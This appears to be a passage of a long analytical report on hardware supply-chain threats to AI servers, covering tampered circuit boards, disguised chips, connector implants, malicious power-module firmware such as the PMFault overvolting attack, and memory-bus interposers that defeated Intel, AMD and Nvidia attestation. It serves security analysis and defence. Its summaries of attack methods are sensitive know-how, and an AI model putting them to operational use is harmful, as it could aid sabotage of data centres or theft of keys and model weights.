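Al Shaffer, a former US deputy under secretary of defense, calls circuit boards the "easiest place to disrupt an electronics chain". According to Read, Shaffer's reason is that someone can hide things in substrates and layers. The claim is fairly strong for sabotage, which "disrupt" suggests, but much weaker for theft.

Shaffer makes a good case that altering a board is a more practical means of sabotage than the usual alternative, altering a chip, which takes far more expensive tools. A bare board can be made to fail without adding any logic, and Harrison and colleagues count thinned traces among the attacks that encryption and firmware checks cannot prevent.

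Shaffer's former job may also explain the emphasis. A missile's circuit board has a known buyer and a small production run, and the missile has to work the one time somebody fires it. A hidden weakness in the board could therefore do serious damage even if its timing is poor. The same weakness would be much less useful against an AI server, which runs all day under observation and has trays that its owner can replace.

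Stealing data is harder because copper only carries signals. Reading data, storing it and choosing where to send it all require a chip, so an attacker who alters a trace must also supply a chip elsewhere or find a flaw in one already there. The main board also carries only part of a model's data traffic. While a GPU runs a model, it mostly reads the weights from the memory stacks inside its own package, and these reads never cross the board. The weights do cross the board when the server loads them, but if the links are encrypted, a copy would be useless to the attacker.

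Most of the attacks that Harrison and colleagues reviewed exploited missing or faulty digital protections, such as processors that ran code without checking it. They conclude that better design could have stopped most of them, wherever the attacker put the hardware. This suggests that even an attack hidden deep inside a board can be stopped if the server's designers use those protections. The conclusion does not cover the analog and control wires where a fabricator would have the most freedom.

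Even for sabotage, boards are doubtful as the easiest point of attack if the alternatives include altering firmware at final assembly, where an attacker can choose both the customer and the time of failure. A board fabricator usually can't choose the customer, and can't choose the time unless it also embeds a working chip in the board. Boards are probably the easiest point for an attacker who has influence over a Chinese fabricator but no access further along the supply chain.

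### Chip substrates

A manufacturer could alter a chip substrate in the same ways as a bare board. Its wires are several times finer than the main board's, and it carries the GPU's power and every link that leaves the package. Traffic between the GPU and its memory stacks runs through a separate layer of very fine wiring above the substrate, so an altered substrate would not give an attacker direct access to the weights as the GPU reads them from memory.

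Early failure is the more realistic threat. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025), a paper by researchers in Dresden, examines Trojans that make the connections inside a chip package wear out through electromigration. This kind of wear is more plausible in the package than on a main board because the package's smaller connections can carry a much denser current. It could cause a delayed glitch or a complete failure, and the cause may be hard to find with X-ray inspection. But the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the manufacturing technology and the design, and routine checks of current density may reveal a change made in the design files.

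Packaging companies test mainly for defects and durability, not for deliberate changes. But they have a strong incentive to investigate failures, because a bad substrate can ruin a package full of expensive silicon. The finished package is also tested at full speed before it is soldered to a main board. A buried component would have to fit into a much smaller space than on a main board and get past these checks. It might not look out of place, though, because some chip packages already have small pieces of silicon embedded in their substrates.

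A substrate maker knows which GPU its product is for. But it is even further up the supply chain from the final buyer than the main board's fabricator, so it would have to alter substrates without knowing which server maker or data center would receive them.

Most substrates for AI GPUs come from outside China, so an attacker with influence only in China would have to recruit someone at a foreign company, and that person would have to get the altered substrate past the package tests. An attacker who only wants servers to fail could more easily alter a main board made in Guangdong.

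## Passive parts and connectors as insertion points

The phrase "compromised capacitor" can mean a real capacitor that fails early because it was badly made, or a chip in a package that looks like a capacitor. A bad capacitor can break a server but can't steal data. A disguised chip could in principle do both, but it is much harder to get working and to deliver to a chosen buyer. Connectors and cables are better places to hide a chip because they have room inside and already carry data.

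### What a real passive component can do

A dishonest factory can't make a real capacitor that records a password or rewrites firmware. Those tasks require computing, which needs a part in which one signal switches another on or off. A resistor sets the ratio of voltage to current, a capacitor stores charge, and an inductor opposes changes in current. None of them has a separate input for the switching signal. A capacitor can hold a single bit as charge, as those in memory chips do, but it takes a transistor to write the bit and read it back.

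A manufacturer can make a capacitor that fails, and the effect depends on how it fails. When ceramic capacitors fail, 49% short-circuit, 29% drift in value and 22% stop conducting, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship systems command. On a server board, many capacitors sit side by side between a supply voltage and ground. If one stops conducting, the others compensate and probably nobody notices. If one shorts, it can pull down the whole supply and stop the board.

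*SenTrojan* shows that adding or changing one ordinary component in a sensor circuit can make some sensors respond to outside signals. After such a change, sound shifted an inclination sensor's reading by up to 159 degrees. Outside signals could raise one temperature reading by 27.1°C, compared with 5.6°C before the alteration. The component changes how a nearby amplifier responds but does no computing itself, and someone has to send the signal from close by.

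Such a change could shut down a server but not reveal data. The attacker also has to choose one position on one circuit, which a designer or an assembly worker can do but a capacitor factory can't.

### A chip disguised as a resistor

A chip the size of a resistor could compute, but it would need power, a position on a useful wire and enough information about the signal there to change it sensibly. The first two needs often conflict. Most capacitors connect a supply to ground, so a chip in that position would have power but no access to data, while a chip replacing a resistor in a signal's path would have access to data but no steady supply. Mehta and colleagues recount that the disputed 2018 report about Supermicro described chips that looked like signal couplers. Such chips would have faced this problem.

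Later that year the security researcher Trammell Hudson tested whether such a device could work, and described the results in a conference talk, *Modchips of the State*. A server's management controller reads its firmware from a separate memory chip each time it starts. On the Supermicro board Hudson studied, the data pass through a resistor with an area of about 1.2 square millimeters. Hudson built a device to replace the resistor and alter the data on their way to the controller.

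The device sometimes made the controller accept a false piece of its stored settings and run a command of Hudson's choosing, which printed a message. An attacker who can run commands on the controller could then reach the server's main memory. The attack would be hard to find because it leaves the contents of the memory chip unchanged. An engineer who removed the chip and read it would see only genuine firmware, and installing a new chip would not remove the implant.

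But the device was larger than the resistor it was meant to replace, and it worked on only about one in 80 starts. It had no power connection of its own and could make only limited changes to the data. Hudson thinks the size and reliability can be fixed, since a small processor now fits in less space than the resistor. That is plausible, but the test did not show a complete working implant of that size.

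The low success rate would matter more to an attacker with one target than to one with many. If a controller restarted ten times in its life, a device with Hudson's odds would have about a 12% chance of working at least once. If 1,000 altered servers each restarted once, the device would work in about a dozen of them.

### Firmware checks that answer the test

Hudson's device worked because it changed a settings area that had no cryptographic signature. Light Blue Touchpaper found no evidence that one common controller of that generation required signed code.

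The best defense is a controller that verifies its firmware after reading it, using a key built into its own silicon. Changes made between the memory and the controller would then fail the check. A separate security chip that checks only the memory's contents offers weaker protection. Google's Titan chip, for example, validates those contents before the computer starts, but Hudson's device did not change them.

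Settings are harder to protect than code, because the server has to rewrite them and the manufacturer can't sign them in advance. The firmware can at least treat them as data and never run them as commands. The 800-193 guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, go further and tell designers to plan for detecting altered firmware and recovering from it.

Checking firmware signatures would not have stopped every attack on the servers Hudson examined. The Supermicro firmware also had a maintenance console that gave full control without a password, and Hudson found the same weakness on another large manufacturer's board. An implant connected to that console could have bypassed the firmware checks.

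X-rays can distinguish a chip from a real resistor or capacitor because their insides look different. When the security company River Loop took apart a Supermicro board, it found a suspicious component on a pad meant for testing, but an X-ray showed that it was an ordinary inductor.

### How few doctored parts would reach one laboratory

Small passive components such as capacitors reach the board assembly plant on reels of thousands, often through a distributor. A machine takes the parts from the tape in order and places each one wherever the design calls for that value, so nobody at the capacitor factory chooses which part goes on which board.

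Suppose an attacker doctors all 10,000 capacitors on one reel, and a server factory buys one in every 50 reels of this part. If the doctored reel happens to go to that factory, and each server board uses 20 of the capacitors, the reel will supply 500 boards. A laboratory that buys 1% of those boards will get five.

Those five boards carry 100 doctored capacitors. If the parts are defective, any of them might cause a failure. If they are disguised chips, perhaps one position in 20 is on a useful wire, which leaves five useful chips from a reel of 10,000. The chips in the other positions have to work as normal capacitors, or the boards may fail their tests.

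The other 495 boards go to other customers. If each also takes five, 99 other customers will hold evidence of the attack. The attacker also had only a one in 50 chance of getting the reel to the server factory, so getting one there would take 50 doctored reels on average, or half a million parts. Most of those parts would end up in other companies' products, and only about one in 100,000 would be both in the laboratory and on a useful wire.

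Someone at the assembly plant can target a disguised chip much better, because the staff know which reel feeds which position. Companies that use contract manufacturers in China told Hudson they keep their own people on site, mainly to stop the plant from substituting cheap or salvaged parts. One put the chance of substitution without a supervisor at 100%. Those substitutions are made to save money, but a worker could also swap a reel on a spy's behalf. When board assembly leaves China, so does that opportunity, and a capacitor factory that remains there is a worse place from which to target a disguised chip.

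A distributor can also target a particular customer more precisely than a factory can, because it knows who placed each order. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) mentions a demonstration at a hacker conference in late 2019 in which attackers rerouted orders from a distributor of microcontrollers, which are small programmable chips. But the assembly plant, not the laboratory, usually orders a server's capacitors. Tampering with that order would get a reel of altered capacitors to the right plant, but 99 other customers would also receive altered boards.

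### The faulty capacitors of the early 2000s

Bad capacitors have already spread through the computer industry by accident. In late 2001, users began reporting that aluminum electrolytic capacitors on their motherboards were bulging and failing early. These small metal cans, filled with a conducting liquid or paste, smooth the power supply. Factories had made the bad ones by the million for several suppliers, and they may have caused hundreds of thousands of machines to fail early, according to *Identification of Missing or Insufficient Electrolyte Constituents in Failed Aluminum Electrolytic Capacitors* (Hillman and Helmold, 2004).

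People who repaired computers were among the first to notice the pattern of capacitor failures. IEEE Spectrum's *Leaking Capacitors Muck up Motherboards* describes Gary Headlee, a repairer in Utah who received as many as ten broken boards a day in the mail and fixed about 1,200. A computer builder in Arizona noticed the same fault in other brands. The cause was easy to spot once someone opened the case, because the capacitors bulged.

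The liquid lacked the additives needed to keep it stable, so the capacitors produced hydrogen gas until they burst. IEEE Spectrum traces the mistake to a stolen and incomplete formula, though the magazine's source was anonymous and the company accused of buying the formula denied doing so. Tests by Japanese manufacturers suggested the parts lasted at most half their rated 4,000 hours. A machine running day and night reaches 2,000 hours in about 12 weeks, long after it has passed its factory tests.

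The leaking capacitors were difficult to trace because most of those that American repairers found carried the name Tayeh, which did not belong to any known capacitor maker, and many had no brand at all. Dennis Zogbi, who published a trade magazine on passive components, suspected that contract manufacturers had bought from suppliers their customers had not approved to save money.

Buying from an approved supplier did not always keep faulty parts out. Between 2003 and 2005, Dell's suppliers used faulty capacitors from Nichicon, a respected Japanese manufacturer. *Dell Under Fire Again over OptiPlex Failure Issue* (Burt, 2010) reports, based on court documents, that Dell replaced the motherboards in 22% of the 21 million affected desktop computers it sold. That would be about 4.6 million boards. New York City had problems with more than 20% of its 5,000 machines, and Microsoft with 11% of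 its 2,800. In response to press coverage of a customer's lawsuit, Dell said the overall failure rate was "dramatically lower" than reported and that the fault had affected the whole industry.

These failures were expensive, and Dell reportedly took a $300 million charge. But they would have been a poor way to attack one laboratory, because they hit a city government, a software company and home users over months and years, and an attacker could not have chosen the day. A supplier would also have had a strong commercial reason not to take part, since many buyers stopped dealing with Taiwanese capacitor makers altogether, even those that denied making any bad parts.

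AI servers rely heavily on ceramic capacitors, which contain no liquid and do not bulge when they fail, so a repairer might take longer to find a bad batch. But a Vera Rubin rack has about a million components, so even if only one in a million failed each year, each rack would have about one failure a year. Operators therefore have good reason to investigate any part that fails more often than expected.

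### Connectors with radios inside

A USB plug or a network socket can hold a chip, and its contacts may supply both data and power. The NSA's leaked implant catalogue includes several devices that use this space, and agency staff could fit them to intercepted deliveries. One, COTTONMOUTH-I, hides a radio and other electronics inside a USB plug. The catalogue sheet reproduced in Schneier on Security's *COTTONMOUTH-I* lists 50 for $1,015,000, or about $20,000 each. The Register (2013) gives $200,000 for 50 COTTONMOUTH cables, perhaps because it was describing a different model.

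Another implant, FIREWALK, fits inside a combined network and USB socket. According to its catalogue sheet, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "implants"*, it can copy traffic from a gigabit network, send it out by radio and insert its own traffic. The radio link keeps the stolen data off the owner's network, where monitoring software might notice it, but requires a receiver within range. The sheets show what the agency had developed or was offering, but not where anyone used it.

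Inspectors can mistake ordinary passive parts for implants. According to *Modchips of the State*, people who reported strange hardware in their network sockets had probably found the small transformers that many sockets contain.

An implant in a cable does not need power. In *Reflecthernet* (2026), Granier, Davy and colleagues hid two diodes and two resistors in a network cable. The parts changed how the cable reflected radio waves as data passed through it. The researchers aimed a radio beam at the cable, recorded the reflection, and recovered nearly all the traffic in one direction from three meters away in an office. The link carried 125 million symbols per second, while earlier attacks of this type on digital links had reached about 2 million.

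This implant would be hard to use in a data center. The attacker needs two antennas and specialist radio equipment within a few meters of the right cable, among metal racks that reflect the beam. The implant works on 100-megabit links, so a gigabit link has to drop to that speed, which software at both ends can detect. Granier and colleagues say the implant might stop a very long cable from working. If the traffic is encrypted, the attacker gets only encrypted data.

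### High-speed connectors leave little room for an addition

How much an added part disturbs a link's signal depends largely on the part's size relative to the signal's wavelength. The main signal in the Reflecthernet cable reaches 31.25 megahertz, where its wavelength in the cable is about six meters, so a part a few millimeters long barely disturbs it.

The copper links between GPUs are much more sensitive to alterations. In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, each pair of wires in the backplane carries about 200 gigabits per second, using roughly 100 billion symbols per second, 800 times the rate in the Reflecthernet test. At 50 gigahertz, the top of the frequency range such a signal needs, a wave in the cable is about four millimeters long. A one-millimeter side branch is a quarter of that wavelength and acts almost like a short circuit at that frequency. A link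 with such a branch would probably fail its first test or produce a conspicuous number of errors.

An attacker could instead add a chip that receives the signal and sends out a fresh copy. Such chips have legitimate uses, but they give off heat and need power, which the backplane's copper cables don't supply. An added component would interfere less with slower contacts in the same connectors, such as those for management signals.

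The optical modules that connect racks over longer distances are a more plausible place for an implant. They already have chips, power and often firmware, so the presence of these would not raise suspicion. Encrypting the traffic before it reaches the module would protect the contents, but an altered module could still cut the link.

Connectors can also be used for sabotage without any electronics. A 4,000-watt main board supplied at 50 volts draws 80 amperes. An extra thousandth of an ohm of resistance in its power connector would produce 6.4 watts of heat, which could damage the contacts over time. A technician could find the fault with a thermal camera but might well blame a worn or badly seated plug.

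An attacker can target a specific buyer more easily with ordinary network cables than with a custom backplane, because a data center operator may order the cables directly and have them delivered to the data center. Moving server assembly to Texas does not reduce this risk, because cables bought this way never pass through the server factory.

| Test | Defective passive component | Chip disguised as a passive | Network or USB connector or cable | High-speed copper connector |
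|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone alter it? | Yes, at the component factory | Yes, with a custom chip, most usefully at board assembly | Yes, there is room inside | Yes, though adding electronics is difficult |
| Does it touch a useful line? | Yes, often a power supply | Only in a few positions | Yes, data and sometimes power | Yes, data between GPUs |
| Can the attacker choose the buyer? | No | Not from the component factory, but possibly during repair or shipping | Yes, if the seller delivers to the data center | Usually the rack model, not the buyer |
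| Would it survive inspection? | Often, until it fails | Perhaps a camera, but not a suitable X-ray | Perhaps from outside, but not if opened | A weak contact might, an added branch probably not |
| Theft or failure? | Failure | Either | Either | Mostly failure |

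## Power modules as insertion points

Many power modules contain a small controller that sets a processor's voltage and takes commands from the rest of the server, so an attacker could do far more with one than with a capacitor or a copper trace. Researchers have used such a controller to destroy server processors and to extract an encryption key. But they reached the controller through software, and there is much less evidence of what a dishonest supplier could do to an AI server.

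### From the rack to the processor

Power reaches an AI processor through the rack's power supplies, then a converter inside each server, and finally voltage regulators. The most advanced chips run at about 0.8 volts, according to Electronic Design's *A New Playbook for Data Center Power Supplies*. At that voltage, every 1,000 watts requires 1,250 amperes, so designers put the regulators very close to the chip to avoid wasting power in the copper.

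Some racks also have battery or capacitor units that maintain the 50-volt supply during an interruption, according to Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025). These units could keep power flowing if a rack power supply cut out briefly, but not if a regulator did, because the regulator is downstream of them.

Racks that distribute power at 800 volts may have fewer conversion stages. The Component Club's *Navitas Pushes 800 VDC Directly to 6 V in AI Power* (2026) describes a board that converts 800 volts to 6 in one step, without the usual stage at about 50 volts. A buyer would have fewer units to check, but each would carry more of the server's power.

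A module's controller chip stores the target voltage and the limits at which the module should shut down, and it may run its own code. The server reads temperatures and changes settings over a two-wire link, usually one that follows the PMBus standard. Electronic Design's *PMBus Defines Standard For Digital Control Of Power Management Subsystems* lists both firmware upgrades and a write-protection signal as optional functions, so a manufacturer can offer the upgrades without the protection.

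### PMFault

*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed what an attacker could do with this link on a widely used Supermicro motherboard with a 2017 Intel Xeon processor. The paper assumed the attacker already had administrator rights on the server's operating system, but the attacker needed no physical access or password for the management controller.

The board's wiring made the attack possible. By default, the management controller shared a link with the processor's voltage regulator, which carried out the controller's commands. The controller accepted commands from the operating system without a login, and it accepted altered firmware because it did not properly check where the firmware came from.

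A processor whose voltage drops too low makes arithmetic errors before it crashes. Chen and Oswald caused such errors inside an SGX enclave, a protected area Intel designed to keep data secret even from the server's administrator. The enclave was producing RSA signatures, which depend on two secret prime numbers. For speed, it calculated each signature in two halves, one for each prime. An error in only one half makes the signature right for one prime and wrong for the other, and simple arithmetic on the faulty signature then reveals both primes. The researchers recovered the private key 66 times in 253 attempts over about nine hours.

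Chen and Oswald also made the regulator deliver 2.84 volts for about a millisecond, above the processor's maximum of 1.52 volts. Two such surges destroyed the processor within seconds. The researchers repeated the test on an identical processor, then stopped because of the cost and waste.

The researchers crashed two other Supermicro boards of the same generation by lowering the voltage. On an ASRock board with a regulator from a different company, they could cut power to the processor, and someone then had to disconnect the server's power by hand to recover it. They couldn't set a precise voltage on that board because they lacked documentation for the regulator.

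### What manufacturers changed

Supermicro responded by requiring signed firmware on the management controller. Once a customer installs the signed firmware, the controller will not go back to unsigned firmware, according to Supermicro's *Voltage Regulator Module (VRM) and Inter-Integrated Circuit (I²C) Overvolting/Undervolting, January 2023* (2023). The notice lists Supermicro's 11th- and 12th-generation boards as affected, but Chen and Oswald found that a 12th-generation board already blocked their attacks by checking firmware signatures and filtering commands to the regulator. They tested one model, while the notice covers whole product lines, which may explain the difference.

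Chen and Oswald doubted that signatures would be enough, because the regulator had no fixed upper limit and anyone who found another way onto the link could still destroy a processor. Later events partly support them. Supermicro has since disclosed flaws in the signature checks on selected boards from the 11th to the 14th generation, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes how an attacker could get around an incomplete fix for a 2025 flaw. However, an attacker who controls the management controller can control the voltage only if the board's wiring and filters allow it.

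The System Management Interface Forum, which is responsible for PMBus, acknowledged the problem in *PMBus® Specification Working Group Addressing Security Concerns* (2023). Since 2005 the standard had relied on the other devices on the link to keep intruders out. The forum promised a new version in which a server could authenticate its power devices and restrict who may change their settings. It now lists a 112-page PMBus profile for secure devices, dated July 2026.

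Regulators with some protection are already on sale. Texas Instruments (2021), in a note revised in 2024, describes models with a 16-bit passkey that allow three wrong guesses each time the power comes on. There are 65,536 possible keys, so guessing the right one would take about 11,000 restarts on average. The company's more secure models use a 32-byte secret to prove their identity and to check updates. These protections don't help servers that already have older regulators.

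### AI chips and bad power

The PMFault evidence is old and concerns an old processor. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have looked more at how AI calculations respond to a poor power supply than at who could cause one. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) proposes deliberately lowering a GPU's voltage while it trains an image-recognition network, because small random errors can make the network harder to fool. The voltage must be low enough to cause errors but high enough for the training to finish.

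If that range exists on an AI server's GPUs, a malicious regulator could keep a processor in it without crashing the machine. But errors that improve one kind of network would not reliably ruin another. A saboteur would do better to corrupt particular calculations, which requires knowing when they happen. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated fault attacks on machine learning models using voltage, lasers and other methods. *AFarePart* (2025) lists malicious vendors among those who might use voltage glitches to make an AI chip less accurate, but it assumes this threat to design against it and does not demonstrate it.

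Nvidia's GPU security features would not stop a module from cutting the power. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that these features keep data secret and unaltered but do not guarantee that the machine stays available.

Power engineers take malicious firmware seriously. In *The Need for CyberSecurity in Power Supplies, Converters and Systems*, Quinn and Swenson (2026) propose a conference session with speakers from Intel, Texas Instruments, IBM and Advanced Energy. Intel's Robert Santucci warns in the proposal that someone could change a regulator's safety limits to permit damage, or install firmware with a weakness to exploit later. These warnings come from people who design the parts, but they are not based on an experiment.

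### A supplier and an intruder have different advantages

Chen and Oswald's main remedy for overvoltage is a regulator with a hardwired limit. The limit would stop an intruder, but a malicious manufacturer could leave it out. Signed firmware has the same weakness, because a signature shows who approved the code, and a dishonest supplier can sign its own malicious code. In Quinn and Swenson's proposal, IBM's Justin Henspeter asks separately for signatures and for untampered source code.

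A supplier could also design the module to report false readings. A server gets its processor's voltage partly from the regulator, which could report 0.8 volts while delivering a different voltage. Chen and Oswald recommend that processors measure their own supply voltage, which would help against a dishonest supplier as well as an intruder. This would work better against a slow drop than against a surge, which might cause damage before anything could react.

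An intruder knows which machine they have reached and can see what it is doing. Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage a little at a time, watched for a wrong result and restarted the server when it crashed. A regulator measures current and temperature but has no access to the computation's result, so even if it caused a useful error, someone would still have to collect the faulty signature. Some disruption requires no special access. *Bit2Watt* (2026) considers a customer who rents GPUs and disturbs the power supply by starting and stopping heavy workloads.

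A supplier and an intruder could also work together. The supplier could build in a hidden command that removes the voltage limit, and the intruder could send it years later. The supplier would not have to choose when to attack in advance. The intruder would not have to defeat the regulator's protections, but would still need a route onto the link.

The closest experiment to a supplier attack used a much simpler device. *FANDEMIC*, a 2022 paper by Tsang, Joseph and colleagues, considers a dishonest employee who loads firmware near the end of production. The researchers altered a small sensor device's firmware so that it gave the power management chip the wrong settings, which corrupted the sensor readings. They also discussed faster aging and battery failure but did not demonstrate them. They argued that tests of the device's digital logic would probably miss the change, but that measuring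 the supply voltages might reveal it.

Tsang and colleagues altered the main processor's firmware and left the power chip unchanged. Their attack would therefore take place at final assembly, which has largely moved out of China for American customers' AI servers. An attacker at a module factory would instead have to change the module's own code or settings before it shipped.

### Three companies in one module

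One company may build a power module, another may make its controller chip and a third may write its firmware, each in a different country. The companies that build the modules are mostly Taiwanese, American and European, and a few also make the controller chip. Their nationalities don't show where the firmware was written or, in most cases, where the chip's maker is based.

The hardware and code in a server power supply can come from companies in different countries. *Modular Hardware System* (Artman, Sellman et al., 2022) sets out a draft standard for these units, with contributors from Dell, Google, Microsoft and other companies. It provides for a configuration file, firmware updates while the unit is in the server, and messages the unit can use to prove its identity and state. In *OCP Power Supply*, Microchip offers controller chips with ready-made security code for such a unit. A Taiwanese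 company could therefore build a power supply in Thailand around an American chip, with some American code and some written by a contractor in Shenzhen.

The chip maker could alter the silicon but sells the same chip for thousands of products. The module maker chooses the other parts and often loads the settings, and it may know which rack the module is for. The firmware author could add malicious code in an update after the server is in use, without access to a factory. Federal limits on certain Chinese chips apply based on who made the silicon, so they would not cover a Chinese contractor's code on an American chip.

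Staff at a Texas assembly plant could compare a module's firmware with an approved copy, if they could read it from the module. That would catch a change someone made at the module factory, but not one made by the firmware's author, because the approved copy would contain that change too.

### Destruction, timed failure, errors and theft

| Result | Remote attacker | Malicious supplier |
|---|---|---|
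| Destroyed processor | Demonstrated on two Intel processors | Conjectured |
| Failure at a chosen time | Demonstrated, by switching off an ASRock server's processor | Conjectured |
| Computing errors | Demonstrated on an Intel processor | Demonstrated only on a small sensor device, through altered firmware |
| Data theft | Demonstrated for an encryption key, with administrator rights | Conjectured, and probably needs an accomplice |

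Destruction is the most plausible of the conjectures. The regulator on Chen and Oswald's board could already deliver a destructive voltage, so its manufacturer would not have needed to add hardware. Replacement would also be expensive, because the regulators in a Vera Rubin tray are on a board with two GPUs, whereas a technician can swap a rack power supply quickly.

An attacker would find it harder to time the failure of modules that receive no outside signal. Suppose each module's code shuts it down after 5,000 hours of operation, or about seven months. If an operator installed its racks evenly over 90 days, the shutdowns would also be spread over 90 days. About 8% of the racks would fail in the first week, and the operator could then start investigating the rest. The timing would still be much more predictable than with a thinned copper trace, and modules that read the date from the server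 could stop every rack at once. An operator who sent the failed modules back to their manufacturer for diagnosis might be giving the evidence to the attacker.

As with other parts, theft is difficult because model weights never pass through a regulator. The regulator's current does rise and fall with the processor's work, and researchers have long extracted cryptographic keys from small devices by measuring their power use. Doing this to a GPU that runs thousands of operations at once would be much harder. At PMBus speeds of 100 kilohertz to 1 megahertz, the management link could carry a 32-byte key in less than three milliseconds. But the link ends inside the server, so the key would still have to get out through the management controller or another device with a network connection.

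### The five tests

The answers depend on which of the three companies the attacker controls.

| Test | Module maker | Controller chip maker | Firmware author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone alter it? | Yes, the parts and often the settings | Yes, but changing silicon is expensive | Yes, without entering a factory |
| Does it touch a useful line? | Yes, the processor's supply and often a management link | Yes, through the module | Yes, through the module |
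| Can the attacker choose the buyer? | Often only the rack model, but yes for a customer's own design | Rarely | Yes, if one customer gets its own version or update |
| Would it survive inspection? | An added part might not, but altered settings would pass an X-ray | Probably, if the module worked normally | Yes against X-rays, and against signature checks if the author's company signs the code |
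| Theft or failure? | Mostly failure | Mostly failure | Mostly failure, with theft possible if another device helps |

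## Devices placed on the memory bus and servers designed not to trust the board

Designers can build a server so that a hostile board can extract little from the data it carries, but they can't stop that board from failing. Current servers only partly protect the data. In 2025, university researchers bypassed the memory protections of Intel and AMD server processors with homemade devices, one of which cost less than 50 euros. But the researchers had physical access to the servers and control of their software, which a parts supplier normally would not have.

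### Four protections

The first protection checks the server's firmware before it runs. The firmware's maker computes a short digest of the code and signs it with a private key. At each start, a chip in the server recomputes the digest and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If even one bit of the code has changed, the check fails and the chip blocks the code. This stops altered firmware, whether someone swapped it in at a factory or in a warehouse. It does not stop code that was malicious when its maker signed it. A chip that checks only the stored copy can also miss a change made on the way to the processor, as Hudson showed with a resistor-sized device.

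Attestation lets someone check remotely what a server is running. As the server starts, the processor records a digest of the software it loads and signs the result. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the signed report shows customers that the machine ran the code they wanted. They can then send it their data or decryption keys. The report covers software and the identity of some chips, but not copper, capacitors or connectors, which have no digest. The report is also worthless if somebody steals the signing key.

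Memory encryption protects data on the wires between the processor and the memory modules. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it returns, so the board carries only encrypted data, or ciphertext. Intel and AMD use memory encryption in trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas such as the SGX enclave in the PMFault experiments. SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Nvidia calls its version for GPUs Confidential Computing.

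Link encryption similarly protects data moving between processors and GPUs. The two chips agree on a secret key, then encrypt and number each message and attach a check value, so the receiver can detect a message that has been changed or sent twice. A hostile board can still interrupt the traffic, but it cannot read or forge it.

| Protection | Does it stop altered firmware? | Does it stop someone reading the wires? | Does it stop changed or replayed data? |
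|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signature check | Yes, if the signer is honest | No | No |
| Attestation | It reveals altered software, if the signing key is secret | No | No |
| Memory encryption on current servers | No | Mostly | Not reliably |
| Link encryption | No | Yes | Yes, by detecting it |

### Why memory is the weak point

Link encryption has a capable chip at each end, but an ordinary memory module can't do cryptography, so the processor has to do all of it. The processor uses a simpler method called deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same.

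If a program stores either a one or a zero at a certain address, an observer of the memory bus sees only two ciphertexts there. Anyone who learns which is which can read the value from then on. The method works much less well on a model's weights, because the processor encrypts 128 bits at a time. That is enough for eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Cryptographic keys are an easier target because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

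Encryption alone also does not show whether data are current. Suppose a server locks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count in memory. Someone who controls the wires could save the ciphertext for a count of zero and put it back after nine guesses. The processor would decrypt it to a valid count of zero and allow more guesses.

To prevent this, the processor must track the latest version of every block of memory. Intel's original SGX did so on PCs, but only for a small area of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection when it moved SGX to servers and raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

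Memory addresses also leak information. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) points out that they leave the processor unencrypted because ordinary memory couldn't decrypt them. An observer can therefore see which locations a program uses and sometimes infer secrets from the pattern.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

An interposer is a device placed between two parts to read or change what passes between them. Two research groups built interposers that fit between a memory module and its slot. A group led from KU Leuven in Belgium, with the University of Birmingham, built Battering RAM, and a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and later TEE.fail.

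| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| What the device does | Redirects memory traffic | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| Protections it defeated | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's attestation |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data | An Intel attestation key | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD server, false proof of GPU protection |

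Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so someone who is allowed to use one address can reach protected data stored under the other. The team had done this more simply in 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that made a memory module report a false size. Intel and AMD then issued software fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that these fixes look for duplicate addresses only when the server starts, which is why Battering RAM gets around them. KU Leuven says the new attack leaves no trace and could be carried out by people such as data center maintenance staff.

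WireTap only observes traffic on the memory bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted SGX's attestation key. Like Battering RAM, it worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, so owners of newer servers could still hope that DDR5 memory would protect them.

The TEE.fail attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, according to Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues used the attack to take attestation keys from fully updated machines, then used those keys to sign reports for software that had no protection. One forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsense where the software's digests should be, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

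Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from other software on the server, but a device on the memory bus can still read it.

The researchers fooled Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) explains that Nvidia's report does not tie a GPU to the virtual machine that uses it. An attacker can therefore take a genuine report from somebody else's GPU and present it with a forged Intel report. A customer would then believe that a conversation with a language model was protected when it was not. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs that offer the protection.

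Chuang and colleagues used second-hand instruments and simple soldering irons, so their equipment cost surprisingly little. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind. One version of their equipment fits in a briefcase. Goodin reports that the attack takes three minutes, while the forum overview gives about 15, but the two figures may cover different parts of the attack.

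### What the makers say they protect against

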